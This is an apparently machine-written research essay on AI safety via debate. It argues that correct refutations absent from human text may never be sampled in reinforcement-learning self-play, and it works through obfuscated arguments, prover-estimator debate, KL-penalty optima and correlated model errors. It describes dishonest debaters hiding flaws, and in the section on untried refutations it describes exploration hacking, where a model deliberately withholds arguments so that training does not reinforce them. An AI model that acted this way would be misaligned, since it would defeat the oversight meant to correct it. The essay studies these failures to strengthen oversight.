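# Refutations absent from human-written text in superhuman AI debate

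## What does debate training need its debaters to find?

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions that people can neither answer nor check by themselves. Two copies of a model argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the copy the judge picks earns the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that honesty would win because an able opponent can point out what is wrong with a false claim. A statement that shows an opponent's claim or argument to be wrong is called a refutation, and how well the method works depends on the refutations its debaters find.

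Present-day debaters are language models, which begin with the arguments that human writing has made likely. Some false claims may have a correct refutation whose content appears nowhere in that writing. If neither copy of the model in the debate ever tries that refutation, the false claim wins.

Such a model learns in stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict each next word in an enormous body of text, which lets it assign a probability to every possible continuation of a passage. During reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the model toward those that scored well. The algorithm can't strengthen an answer that the model never produces, because that answer never receives a score. In self-play, the model learns by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent improves at the same pace. DeepMind's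 AlphaZero started from random moves and reached superhuman strength at Go this way, in games where the rules of Go determined the winner.

### The game and its central claim

In the simplest debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as favouring whoever said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum. Neither debater is assigned to lie, since each chooses what to argue for. After training, the developer can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

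"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped there would pick Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bali wins.

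In this exchange, a single fact changes the judge's mind each time. If Bob had not thought of expedited service, the judge would have gone to Alaska with no sign that anything was missing. The debaters also leave out nearly everything one could say about the two places, such as Bali's nicer beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. A debate follows one path through a vast tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare it to a game of Go, where the best opening move depends on the whole tree of continuations, but one game between strong players is still evidence about which opening was better. The players' strength is what makes the game useful evidence, because two weak players can both miss the decisive reply.

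"AI Safety via Debate" rests on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," and treats its truth in any particular setting as an empirical question. The paper lists three further hopes that depend on this claim. The first is that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium of the game, meaning a state where neither can do better by changing strategy. The second is that ordinary self-play training comes close to such a state, and the third is that debaters who reach it are about as capable as AI systems trained with no safety measures.

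### What optimal play takes for granted

A little notation shows how much the central claim demands of the refuter. Replace the judge with a function H that takes the question q, Alice's statement x and Bob's reply y, and returns 1 if Alice should win. A debate of two moves then settles whether

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, whether there is a statement x that survives every reply y. The "every" covers all the replies Bob could possibly make, including those that have never occurred to anyone. A real Bob tries replies from some smaller set R. Training against him settles an easier question, whether some x survives every reply in R, and a false x passes whenever all of its refutations lie outside R.

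Longer debates alternate the two quantifiers. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a fast judge such that optimal play in a debate of moderate length gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A fast judge who only checks a proposed solution, with no opponent to attack it, can handle the problems in NP, those whose solutions are quick to verify. The PSPACE theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and overlook nothing. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect trainable models to reach all of PSPACE. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that, under the assumption of unlimited computing power, the honest debater may have to simulate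 an exponential number of steps.

One of the 2018 examples is a debate about how many primes there are below an enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. They keep halving until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, and the judge checks that number. Bob is always choosing between two halves, so his only difficulty is working out which to pick. The passport point in the vacation debate, by contrast, takes almost no computation, and a debater would miss it only if it didn't come to mind.

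The debaters in the paper's one experiment also had few moves to choose from. Two debaters argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, taking turns to reveal single pixels to a judge who saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. Both sides chose their pixels by tree search, with 10,000 simulated continuations per move. The search gave every available pixel the same initial weight, so no refuting pixel started out improbable. The result is encouraging about the game but has little bearing on a debater that starts out far more likely to make some arguments than others.

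### Challenges that no person could think of

Debate's inventors foresaw that useful challenges might be ones that people could not think of. They developed debate while trying to understand amplification, a related proposal in which a person breaks a hard question into subquestions and a model answers them. To save human time, developers also train a second module, the questioner, on the subquestions that people choose, so the checks on an answer are roughly those a person would have thought of.

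In debate, the opponent asks the questions and learns which ones to ask by trying to win. Irving and colleagues argue that debate should therefore work even where strong challenges are "superhumanly difficult to generate", for instance because there are too many potentially relevant subquestions to sift through. Amplification is limited when its questioner imitates a human, but they add that it could gain the same advantage if the questioner also learned through self-play.

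That is a large promise, and whether it holds depends on where self-play begins. In "AI safety via debate" (2018), Alice and Bob start at random, so each at first needs only to beat a random opponent. Later proposals start from pretrained models. The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues even relies on pretraining to help the debaters predict how a human would judge a point. A pretrained debater already imitates human objections before any debate training. In this it resembles the questioner in amplification, whose limits self-play is supposed to remove. The promise can hold only if self-play takes the debater well away from its starting point.

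"AI safety via debate" (2018) says its authors knew of no theory to explain why self-play should reach optimal play. It also describes a cycle that could prevent this. Both debaters become honest and, with no lies to practise on, forget how to point them out, so the first to lie again wins. For near-optimal play, the paper expresses the hope that debaters would sometimes miss arguments without trying to mislead, but calls this hope "far from a solid argument".

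### The whole tree of arguments

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute restated the requirement more exactly in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. They start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it further through debate. Two of their four main claims are about deployment: continued training keeps the error rate from drifting, and the setting can tolerate a few errors. The other two, about debate itself, are that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the game and that the system is rarely wrong in any such equilibrium.

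Nobody can check the second of these against correct answers, because the method is meant for questions where none are available. The paper therefore compares debate with a hypothetical procedure, M, which would take far too much computation to run. M writes out every possible argument and counterargument at every stage and has a judge, in practice a simulated one, rule on every path through the resulting tree. The paper's hypothesis is that M would give correct answers to the questions in scope. Debate then has to reach the same verdicts as M, or as a slightly disturbed version of M, while following a single path. M's tree includes refutations that no human has written, so to match its verdicts the debaters have to know when the threat of such a refutation would change the outcome.

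When rewards have stopped rising in training and the outputs look reasonable, the debaters have probably reached a local equilibrium, in which small changes of strategy no longer increase a debater's reward. This is weaker than a global equilibrium, in which no other strategy, however different, would increase it. Buhl and colleagues concede that they have no good evidence that training won't get stuck in a local minimum before reaching the global equilibrium.

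### Three ways to miss a refutation

When a false claim survives a debate, finding its refutation may have required too much computation, the refutation may have been within the debaters' reach but never tried, or a debater may have tried it and received no credit from the judge. These failures affect different parts of the safety case, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Refutations that exist but take too much computation to find have had the most attention. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They call these obfuscated arguments, and illustrate them with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. The honest debater cites a test showing that the number has prime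 factors. The dishonest one replies that it has none below some number X and none above X. One of those statements must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different, but they could find no such difference on their physics questions. They concluded that the results for debaters with unlimited computation had made them too hopeful, and that an honest debater with limited computation can establish little beyond what it can verify with its own resources.

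Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed a protocol against this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice picks a subclaim she thinks Bob rated too high or too low, says which, and the debate continues there. She earns more the further off he was, if she has the direction right. Suppose she hides one falsehood among ten subclaims and neither debater can tell where it is. Bob gives each subclaim a one-in-ten chance of being false. Whichever she picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only a tenth. If she repeats the trick one level down, it is off by at most a hundredth, so the obfuscation earns her almost nothing.

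The guarantee requires stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not overturn the conclusion. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the statement "most studies support it" stays true even when a sixth of all the studies prove worthless. A long proof in which every step must hold fails if one step is wrong. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by the preprint's definition of stability. Without stability, the protocol rejects honest and dishonest arguments alike. For this reason Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, wrote that the protocol did not solve her original examples. Irving told 80,000 Hours in a June 2026 interview that obfuscated arguments still have no good solution.

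Bob wins these debates by doubting, without ever having to state a refutation. He still has to learn how much to doubt, and the theorem shows only that suitable probabilities exist, so the protocol may not get around every kind of missing refutation. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two models of a billion parameters each on the protocol, and the models settled into degenerate strategies, though results from models this small are weak evidence about stronger ones. UK AISI notes in *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, that the protocol also discards counterarguments, and asks for a version that restores them.

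A refutation can also go unrewarded. The judge may hold a prior belief that no argument shifts, or the point may depend on a concept that the debater cannot explain in the space available. The rules of Go award the game to a winning move whether or not anyone understands it, but the reward in debate depends on a judge's opinion. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out over a long training run, and worry more about systematic ones. However, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives a formal analysis in which even small amounts of random error in the judge's feedback can do disproportionate damage to what the learner ends up with.

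The remaining case, and the subject here, is a refutation that the debater has enough compute to find but never tries. It differs from one that needs too much compute in that some other version of the debater, with the same size and computing budget, would produce it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of a debate over computer code in which the reviewing debater says that a function returns a wrong value. The coding debater traces through the function to defend it, the reviewer disputes what one library call does, and the coder cites the documentation. The reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version of the library. That last statement is the leaf claim, the small claim at which the debate stops and which the judge can settle directly. Human writing contains countless objections like these, so a language model will readily make them too. But some bugs may call for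 a kind of objection that no reviewer has ever raised. Such an objection may be just as short and easy to check, and well within the model's ability to work out, but it has no effect on training until one of the copies of the model makes it.

Using two copies of one model does not help with this. Irving and colleagues recommend it with good reason, since a stronger Alice could tell lies that a weaker Bob cannot refute. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Irving also says that results of this type need some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". Such a guarantee keeps Alice from hiding a flaw she knows about, but it does not help when neither debater has thought of the flaw, and identical copies will tend to overlook the same things.

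A model might also deliberately withhold a good argument so that training does not reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and regard it as the main danger at this step, though they describe that view as mostly a hunch. Debaters can also fail to find a good argument without meaning to. Rewards then level off because neither copy gains from anything it tries, which looks like success from the outside. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), adversarial self-play prevented the collapse in accuracy that occurred without it, but accuracy then levelled off below what training on known correct answers achieves. The reason is still unknown, but it could be untried refutations, a weak judge, or debaters that cannot yet sustain an argument. Irving told 80,000 Hours that when current models reason back and forth against each other, their accuracy decays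 within a few turns.

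## What makes a refutation absent from human text?

An unwritten refutation is a correct refutation whose content, not just its wording, is absent from the human text the debater trained on. "Content" is imprecise here, because a refutation can differ slightly or greatly from everything in print.

### Degrees of absence

The smallest way a refutation can differ from human text is in its wording. Perhaps nobody has ever typed "the passport office needs more weeks than you have left", but Alice makes this objection in the vacation debate, and travellers have made it many times. Language models routinely write new sentences like this. Because the content is old, it doesn't count as a refutation absent from human text.

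A familiar kind of objection can also apply to a new case. If the developer in the earlier code debate wrote the program this morning, no text mentions its mismatched library version, but people have found the same fault in many other programs. The debater has to recognise that the objection applies and then look up the details. Much everyday refutation is probably like this.

Other refutations combine facts that are all in print but nobody has put together. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The construction came from algebraic number theory, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. A debater can know every fact used in such a refutation and still miss it, because a million relevant facts form about 500 billion pairs and no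 text identifies the pair that matters.

Some refutations need a concept or method that does not exist yet. For example, in 1891 Georg Cantor published a way to refute any claim to have a numbered list of all infinite decimals. His method constructs a decimal whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first entry, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second entry, and so on. This decimal differs from every entry, so the list is incomplete. The argument is short once someone has thought of constructing such a decimal. A debater who needed a new method like this would have to invent it and then explain it to a judge who had never seen it, so the debater might find the refutation and still lose.

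A refutation may instead rest on a fact that can only be learned by observation. Irving and colleagues point out that debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Practice at arguing doesn't help in such cases. The debater needs a measurement, and the judge needs a way to check that it is genuine.

The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. The unit-distance disproof used known mathematics, yet many mathematicians rate it highly for its novel method.

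### A refutation that fits on one line

Leonhard Euler conjectured that, for any n above 2, it takes at least n nth powers to add up to another nth power. Four fifth powers of positive whole numbers should therefore never sum to a fifth power. The conjecture dates from 1769, according to Open Culture (2018), and stood for almost two centuries. Then Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on Sums of Like Powers*, reported in two sentences that

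27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

The sum works out as follows:

| Term | Value |
|---|---:|
| 27⁵ | 14,348,907 |
| 84⁵ | 4,182,119,424 |
| 110⁵ | 16,105,100,000 |
| 133⁵ | 41,615,795,893 |
| Sum of the four | 61,917,364,224 |
| 144⁵ | 61,917,364,224 |

Euler could have checked this counterexample with a pen in a few minutes, but finding it was much harder. There are about 18 million ways to choose four whole numbers below 144, allowing repeats, and nobody knew in advance that searching up to 144 would be enough. Lander and Parkin ran a direct search on a CDC 6600, the most powerful computer of its time. Hayes (2014), in *Four Fifths = A Fifth*, repeated the search on a laptop in about 30 seconds with a few lines of code.

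No known text from before 1966 contains the equation. A debater trained on everything written up to 1965 would have read about the conjecture but met no counterexample, and imitating what mathematicians had said about it would not have helped. The debater would have needed to run the search or make a very lucky guess, but it would not have needed a new concept. A new method can also produce counterexamples. According to a reader's note on Lander and Parkin's paper at Fermat's Library, Noam Elkies found a method in 1986 that yields an infinite series of them.

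Whether a refutation is absent from human text depends only on what people have written. This is separate from how hard it is to find, which depends on the debater and its tools, and how hard it is to check, which depends on the judge. For example, the prime factors of RSA-2048 are absent from all known text and nobody has a practical way to find them, but a single multiplication would confirm them.

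A refutation can also go unused for decades after it is published. Erdős conjectured that any finite set of whole numbers whose differences are all distinct can be extended to a "perfect difference set", in which, counting round a clock of some size, every possible difference occurs exactly once. He posed the problem in at least 16 papers between 1976 and 1997 and offered $1,000 for a solution. Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, disproved it with the set {1, 2, 4, 8, 13}. While preparing the paper, they found by accident that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample in 1947, three decades before Erdős first posed the problem. A standard book of unsolved problems cites Hall's paper two sentences before stating the conjecture. No language model could find Hall's result for them, even when heavily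 prompted that it existed.

Hall's counterexample is also harder to check than Lander and Parkin's, because showing that no extension of a set will work requires a proof. Alexeev and Mixon were wary enough to have ChatGPT write thousands of lines of proof for Lean, a program that checks formal mathematics. So when a debater fails to raise an objection, the objection may still have been in its training text.

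### Fields with no human experts

People write down objections after they notice mistakes. In fields where many people can notice mistakes, such as programming, they have written many objections that a model can learn to imitate. They have written far fewer in fields that no human has mastered.

Experts who share an error also repeat it. The literature on perfect difference sets contained at least 16 papers that posed a false conjecture and one passage that refuted it. A model trained on that literature would mostly have seen the conjecture treated as open. This happened in a mature branch of mathematics, and in a field beyond human expertise there may be no written refutation at all. Experts may lack the concepts needed to state the objection, as everyone did with the diagonal argument before Cantor. Buhl and colleagues also raise the possibility that some truths can be known only through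 heuristics learned from many examples, which nobody has written out as an argument.

Even so, some familiar objections apply in any field, such as pointing out a contradiction, a wrong sum or a sample that is too small. If a debate can break a strange claim down into ordinary ones, familiar objections may be enough to test those, but nobody has measured how often they would be. Unwritten refutations are probably more common in such fields, though this is an inference from how people come to write objections.

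### Testing whether something was in the training data

The most direct test is to search the training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developers publish all the training data, 3.2 billion documents for one model. An index sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, which lets the tool find the longest stretch of an answer that occurs word for word. The tool takes about four and a half seconds per answer. In one case, a calculation the model used to solve a competition problem appeared verbatim in its training data.

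An exact search misses an idea expressed in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match, and beyond about 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) the tool could no longer trace the code to its true source. Equations are also hard to search for because people write them in many notations. When Hayes searched an online encyclopedia of number sequences for 61917364224, he got 47 hits, none about Euler's conjecture, although the encyclopedia contains the equation. A search can also suggest a match that doesn't exist. OLMoTrace joins overlapping matches for display, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) notes that the joined passage may never occur whole in the corpus.

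A deeper problem is deciding what counts as being in the data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of them. Some passages had near-duplicates in the remaining data, and others followed a pattern the model could continue, such as counting. Under a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. They found no single length of overlap that cleanly separates text in the training data from text outside it.

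Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to infer its contents from the model's behaviour. A membership inference test uses that behaviour to estimate whether the model was trained on a given text. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a version in which the tester supplies the opening of the text, samples many continuations and measures how closely they resemble the real one. Close resemblance suggests that the model was trained on the text, but as the retraining experiment shows, a model can also reproduce a passage that has no exact copy in its training data. The test also requires a candidate text, so it can't be used if nobody knows of a document containing the refutation.

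Other researchers try to measure novelty itself, usually by looking for n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) that are rare or missing in a large body of text. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared this measure with the judgment of 26 professional writers, who read passages of fiction by people and by models. The writers called an expression creative if it was original, made sense and fitted its context. About 91% of the ratings for the quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty fell short of that standard, and a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty. Although the study covered fiction, the measure has the same weakness in debate, because a nonsensical objection can score as highly as a brilliant one.

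Formal mathematics makes it possible to get closer to the novelty of ideas, because a Lean proof records exactly which earlier results it uses. Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, compares those results with what proofs of similar theorems used in an earlier, dated version of Lean's shared library. The score is

S = Σ wᵢ (−log qᵢ),

where qᵢ is the probability that the earlier library gives to a family of results i, and wᵢ is the weight of that family in the proof. With natural logarithms and equal weights, a family with probability one half adds 0.7 and a family with probability one in a thousand adds 6.9, so unexpected tools raise the score. When three mathematicians judged which of two proofs took the less standard route, the score agreed with their majority on 53 of 76 pairs. By Somani's own account, it is blind to novelty that lies in definitions and to unexpected connections between familiar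 tools. It can therefore miss new concepts and new combinations, the two kinds of novelty that matter most for unwritten refutations.

*Proof Perplexity* (2026) criticises the reliance on dated versions of the library and measures how easily a proof step can be reconstructed. Ease of reconstruction is arguably the better measure for debate, because an unwritten refutation does little harm if the model would readily work it out.

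A simpler test is to search earlier literature for the model's answer, but a search can miss published work. Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems labels a problem "open" when, roughly, at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, writing in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), reported published solutions to ten problems that the site did not list as solved. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a curated collection of open problems, also had to drop a problem whose answer was already in the literature.

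Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 of Bloom's open problems. It correctly addressed 13 of them as Erdős intended, but nine of those already had answers in print. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four, entirely because people kept finding earlier work. One solution closely matched a problem from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Another had appeared as an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had settled an Erdős problem. The team checked the agent's reasoning logs and saw no direct copying, but could not rule out that it had learned the solutions in training. They call their count of new results "an upper bound on novelty".

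These figures show why we shouldn't assume that a refutation is unwritten just because experts don't know of it. They are weaker evidence of how often refutations are absent, because the 13 were the problems that an agent could handle in December 2025, and Feng and colleagues judged most of them easy for the right expert. They also think it plausible that people had found even the four remaining answers years earlier and never published them because they seemed unimportant.

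Unpublished work can also make dates misleading. According to Liu, after OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, researchers in the field suggested that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. A proof checker cannot settle this, since it certifies that a proof is valid, not that it is new. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, therefore ask for a search of prior work and expert review as well. A model trained only on text from before a known discovery would remove some of the doubt, provided that no later text was included by mistake.

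## How does training on human text decide which arguments a debater tries?

A language model can produce an argument that appears nowhere in its training text, but the training text affects how probable that argument is. A model's pretraining prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible arguments after pretraining and before any debate training. This prior determines how long a debater would have to practise before it happened to make a particular objection.

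### The probability of a whole argument

A model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the debate so far and on what it has already written, and then draws one. The probability of an argument a, made of tokens w₁ to wₙ, in a context c is the product of these:

p(a | c) = p(w₁ | c) × p(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

If twenty tokens in a row each have a probability of one half, the whole sequence has a probability of about one in a million. A debater may still be likely to make the point the sequence expresses, because it can word that point in thousands of ways. For a refutation, p should therefore be the total probability of all the texts that make the point. By this measure, Alice's objection about the passport is likely, although each exact wording of it is rare.

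An unusual refutation is improbable because every wording of it includes some step that training on human text left unlikely. For example, a debater guessing blindly at Lander and Parkin's four numbers would have one chance in 18 million per try, however it phrased the rest of the sentence.

### What a reward can change

Suppose each argument had its own adjustable score, and the model turned these scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the algorithm adjusts the scores to raise the average reward, the expected push on the score of argument a is proportional to

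p(a) × (r(a) − r̄),

where r(a) is the argument's reward and r̄ is the average reward over everything the model currently argues. The factor p(a) appears because the algorithm learns about an argument only when the model samples it.

Suppose a win earns a reward of 1, a loss earns 0, and the average reward is 0.5. If the model makes a refutation one time in a million and it always wins, the expected push on it is 0.000001 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.0000005. If the model makes a familiar objection 10% of the time and it wins 60% of the time, the expected push is 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.01, which is 20,000 times as large. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) derives the same imbalance for single tokens.

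Even that tiny push is an average over many training runs, most of which never sample the refutation and so give it no credit. Many current methods sample a group of answers to one question and compare each reward with the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every answer in the group fails, each reward equals the average and the reward-driven update from that question is zero. In a debate, this happens to Bob when Alice's false claim beats every reply he samples.

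Training can also make a good refutation rarer. Suppose Bob has three possible replies. The true refutation has probability 5% and always wins, a familiar objection has probability 65% and wins 90% of the time, and a weak objection has probability 30% and never wins. One training step of size 1 under the formula raises the refutation's score by 0.018 and the familiar objection's by 0.172. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, the refutation's probability falls to about 4.8%. Bob's average reward rises from 0.64 to 0.70, so the training curve gives no sign of the problem.

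In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem on which the base model needs at most six samples, on average, to produce the best answer. They prove that REINFORCE, the basic algorithm that follows the formula above, drives the probability of that answer exponentially close to zero while the average reward keeps rising, and that recovery takes exponentially many steps. They call this coverage collapse. A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent it, but in the simplified models they analyse, measuring the penalty from the most recent version of the model instead, and updating that reference repeatedly, prevents the collapse.

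The problem was designed to be hard, and longer training may sometimes reverse the narrowing. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes training that first narrows what a model does, then makes rare but better choices more likely once the common ones have stabilised. This later stage requires the model to still sample the rare choices occasionally.

The formula also leaves out generalisation. A real model has no separate score for each argument, since all its arguments depend on the same weights. If Bob wins by checking the version of a library, he may become more likely to check the version of a compiler, which nobody has yet rewarded him for. So a refutation's probability could rise before the debater ever tries it. I expect this to help most with refutations that resemble ones the debater already makes, and least with ones that need a new concept.

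Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning adds abilities that the base model lacks or mainly makes existing ones more reliable. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recovered 90.5% of a trained model's gain on competition mathematics by giving the base model the trained model's preferred token at about 4% of positions. Within 256 tries, this mixture solved 67.5% of problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

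### A refutation with one chance in a million

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its base version, which helps keep its behaviour stable. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The best possible model under this penalty gives each argument a probability proportional to

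p(a) × exp(r(a)/β),

where p(a) is the base model's probability. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) use this form in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* to study how much a base model limits later training.

A large enough reward can outweigh a very small prior, because the optimum multiplies each reply's prior probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose a refutation has a prior probability p of one in a million, and all other replies earn the same lower reward. The optimum gives the refutation a 50% probability when exp(advantage/β) is about a million, where the advantage is the difference in reward. That requires advantage/β to be about 13.8. If a win is worth 1 more than a loss, β has to be about 0.07. With β at 0.1, the refutation's probability is only about 2%.

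Now suppose training lasts 1,000 steps and samples 64 critiques of the same false claim at each step. If p stays at one in a million, the chance that the refutation appears at least once among the 64,000 critiques is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^64,000 ≈ 6%.

In the other 94% of runs, the optimum still includes the refutation but training has no way of learning that it wins. The two requirements grow at very different rates as the refutation becomes rarer:

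| Probability of the refutation | Average tries to see it once | Chance of seeing it in 64,000 tries | Reward advantage ÷ β for even odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | nearly 100% | 6.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 99.8% | 9.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 47% | 11.5 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 6% | 13.8 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 0.6% | 16.1 |

Making an argument ten times rarer adds only 2.3 to the advantage it needs to be favored at the optimum, but multiplies the number of tries needed to find it by ten. A proof that the optimum of a debate game is honest is therefore only weak evidence about whether training will reach that optimum.

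A cleverer algorithm can avoid only part of this work. Foster and colleagues show that any algorithm that explores by sampling from the model needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of the smaller of two numbers of samples: the largest factor by which the optimum raises an answer's probability, and exp(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward. In the example these are about 500,000 and a million. Algorithms that seek out informative answers can need far fewer rewards, which matters when each reward requires a human verdict, but they still have to do the sampling or a similar amount of other computation.

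### Rewarding the steps

The debater is much more likely to find the refutation if it can do so one step at a time. Suppose the refutation has six steps, each with probability 0.1 once the previous steps are in place. The chance of producing all six at once is again one in a million. But if each correct step is rewarded separately, and the debater keeps that step before looking for the next, each step takes about ten tries and the whole refutation takes about 60. Foster and colleagues prove a similar result under extra assumptions about how the model represents rewards, in which the amount of sampling needed depends on how well the base model covers each token instead of each complete answer.

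A debater can build a refutation step by step only if something can recognise a correct step before the refutation is complete. The debater must also be able to return to a partial argument and continue it, and no single step can be a million-to-one guess.

Tracking down a bug can meet these conditions. The debater runs half the program and checks whether the value is already wrong, then repeats this on smaller parts, and each run settles one step. Finding Lander and Parkin's equation doesn't meet them. Someone who guesses that the first number is 27 can't tell whether that's right until the other three are in place, and a sum that nearly equals a fifth power may share no numbers with one that equals it exactly. A proof checker helps only partly, because it can confirm that a step is valid but not that the step helps complete the proof.

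To reward the early steps of a new kind of argument, a judge would have to recognise them as promising without ever having seen such an argument completed. If the judge instead rewards steps that look promising by familiar standards, the debater will learn to take familiar steps.

### A second copy has the same prior

The two debaters tend to overlook the same arguments because they are copies of one model and have the same prior. Their roles change the context, and an instruction to look for flaws can make some objections much more likely. But if a refutation remains improbable under every instruction the debaters receive, a second copy only adds more attempts that are each unlikely to find it. Self-play may make the problem worse, because Alice gets more reward for false claims that Bob rarely refutes. Training can therefore push her towards claims that neither debater is likely to refute.

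Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much a second model can help. Suppose two models judge a set of false claims and wrongly accept shares e₁ and e₂ of them. The share that both accept is

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5% and independent errors, both models accept 0.5% of the false claims, so the weaker model exposes nine tenths of the better one's mistakes. If the weaker model shares all of those mistakes, both accept 5% and it exposes none.

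Using two different models may not solve this, because models from different companies also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of more than 70 models. They measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. Average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 71% to 82%. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

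It's unclear how much of that similarity is surprising. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the study compared its results with answers to unrelated requests and collected no human answers. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers to the same request passed the study's main similarity threshold even though they expressed different ideas. Pairs in the original data passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. In a new sample of 750 metaphors from 15 more recent models, a river appeared in 80.5%, but there were also many rarer images, such as glaciers and candles. Changing the prompt also made answers more varied. This is mildly encouraging for debate, since an unusual objection may also be among a model's rare answers, and the right instruction could bring it out.

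Questions with known answers give firmer evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

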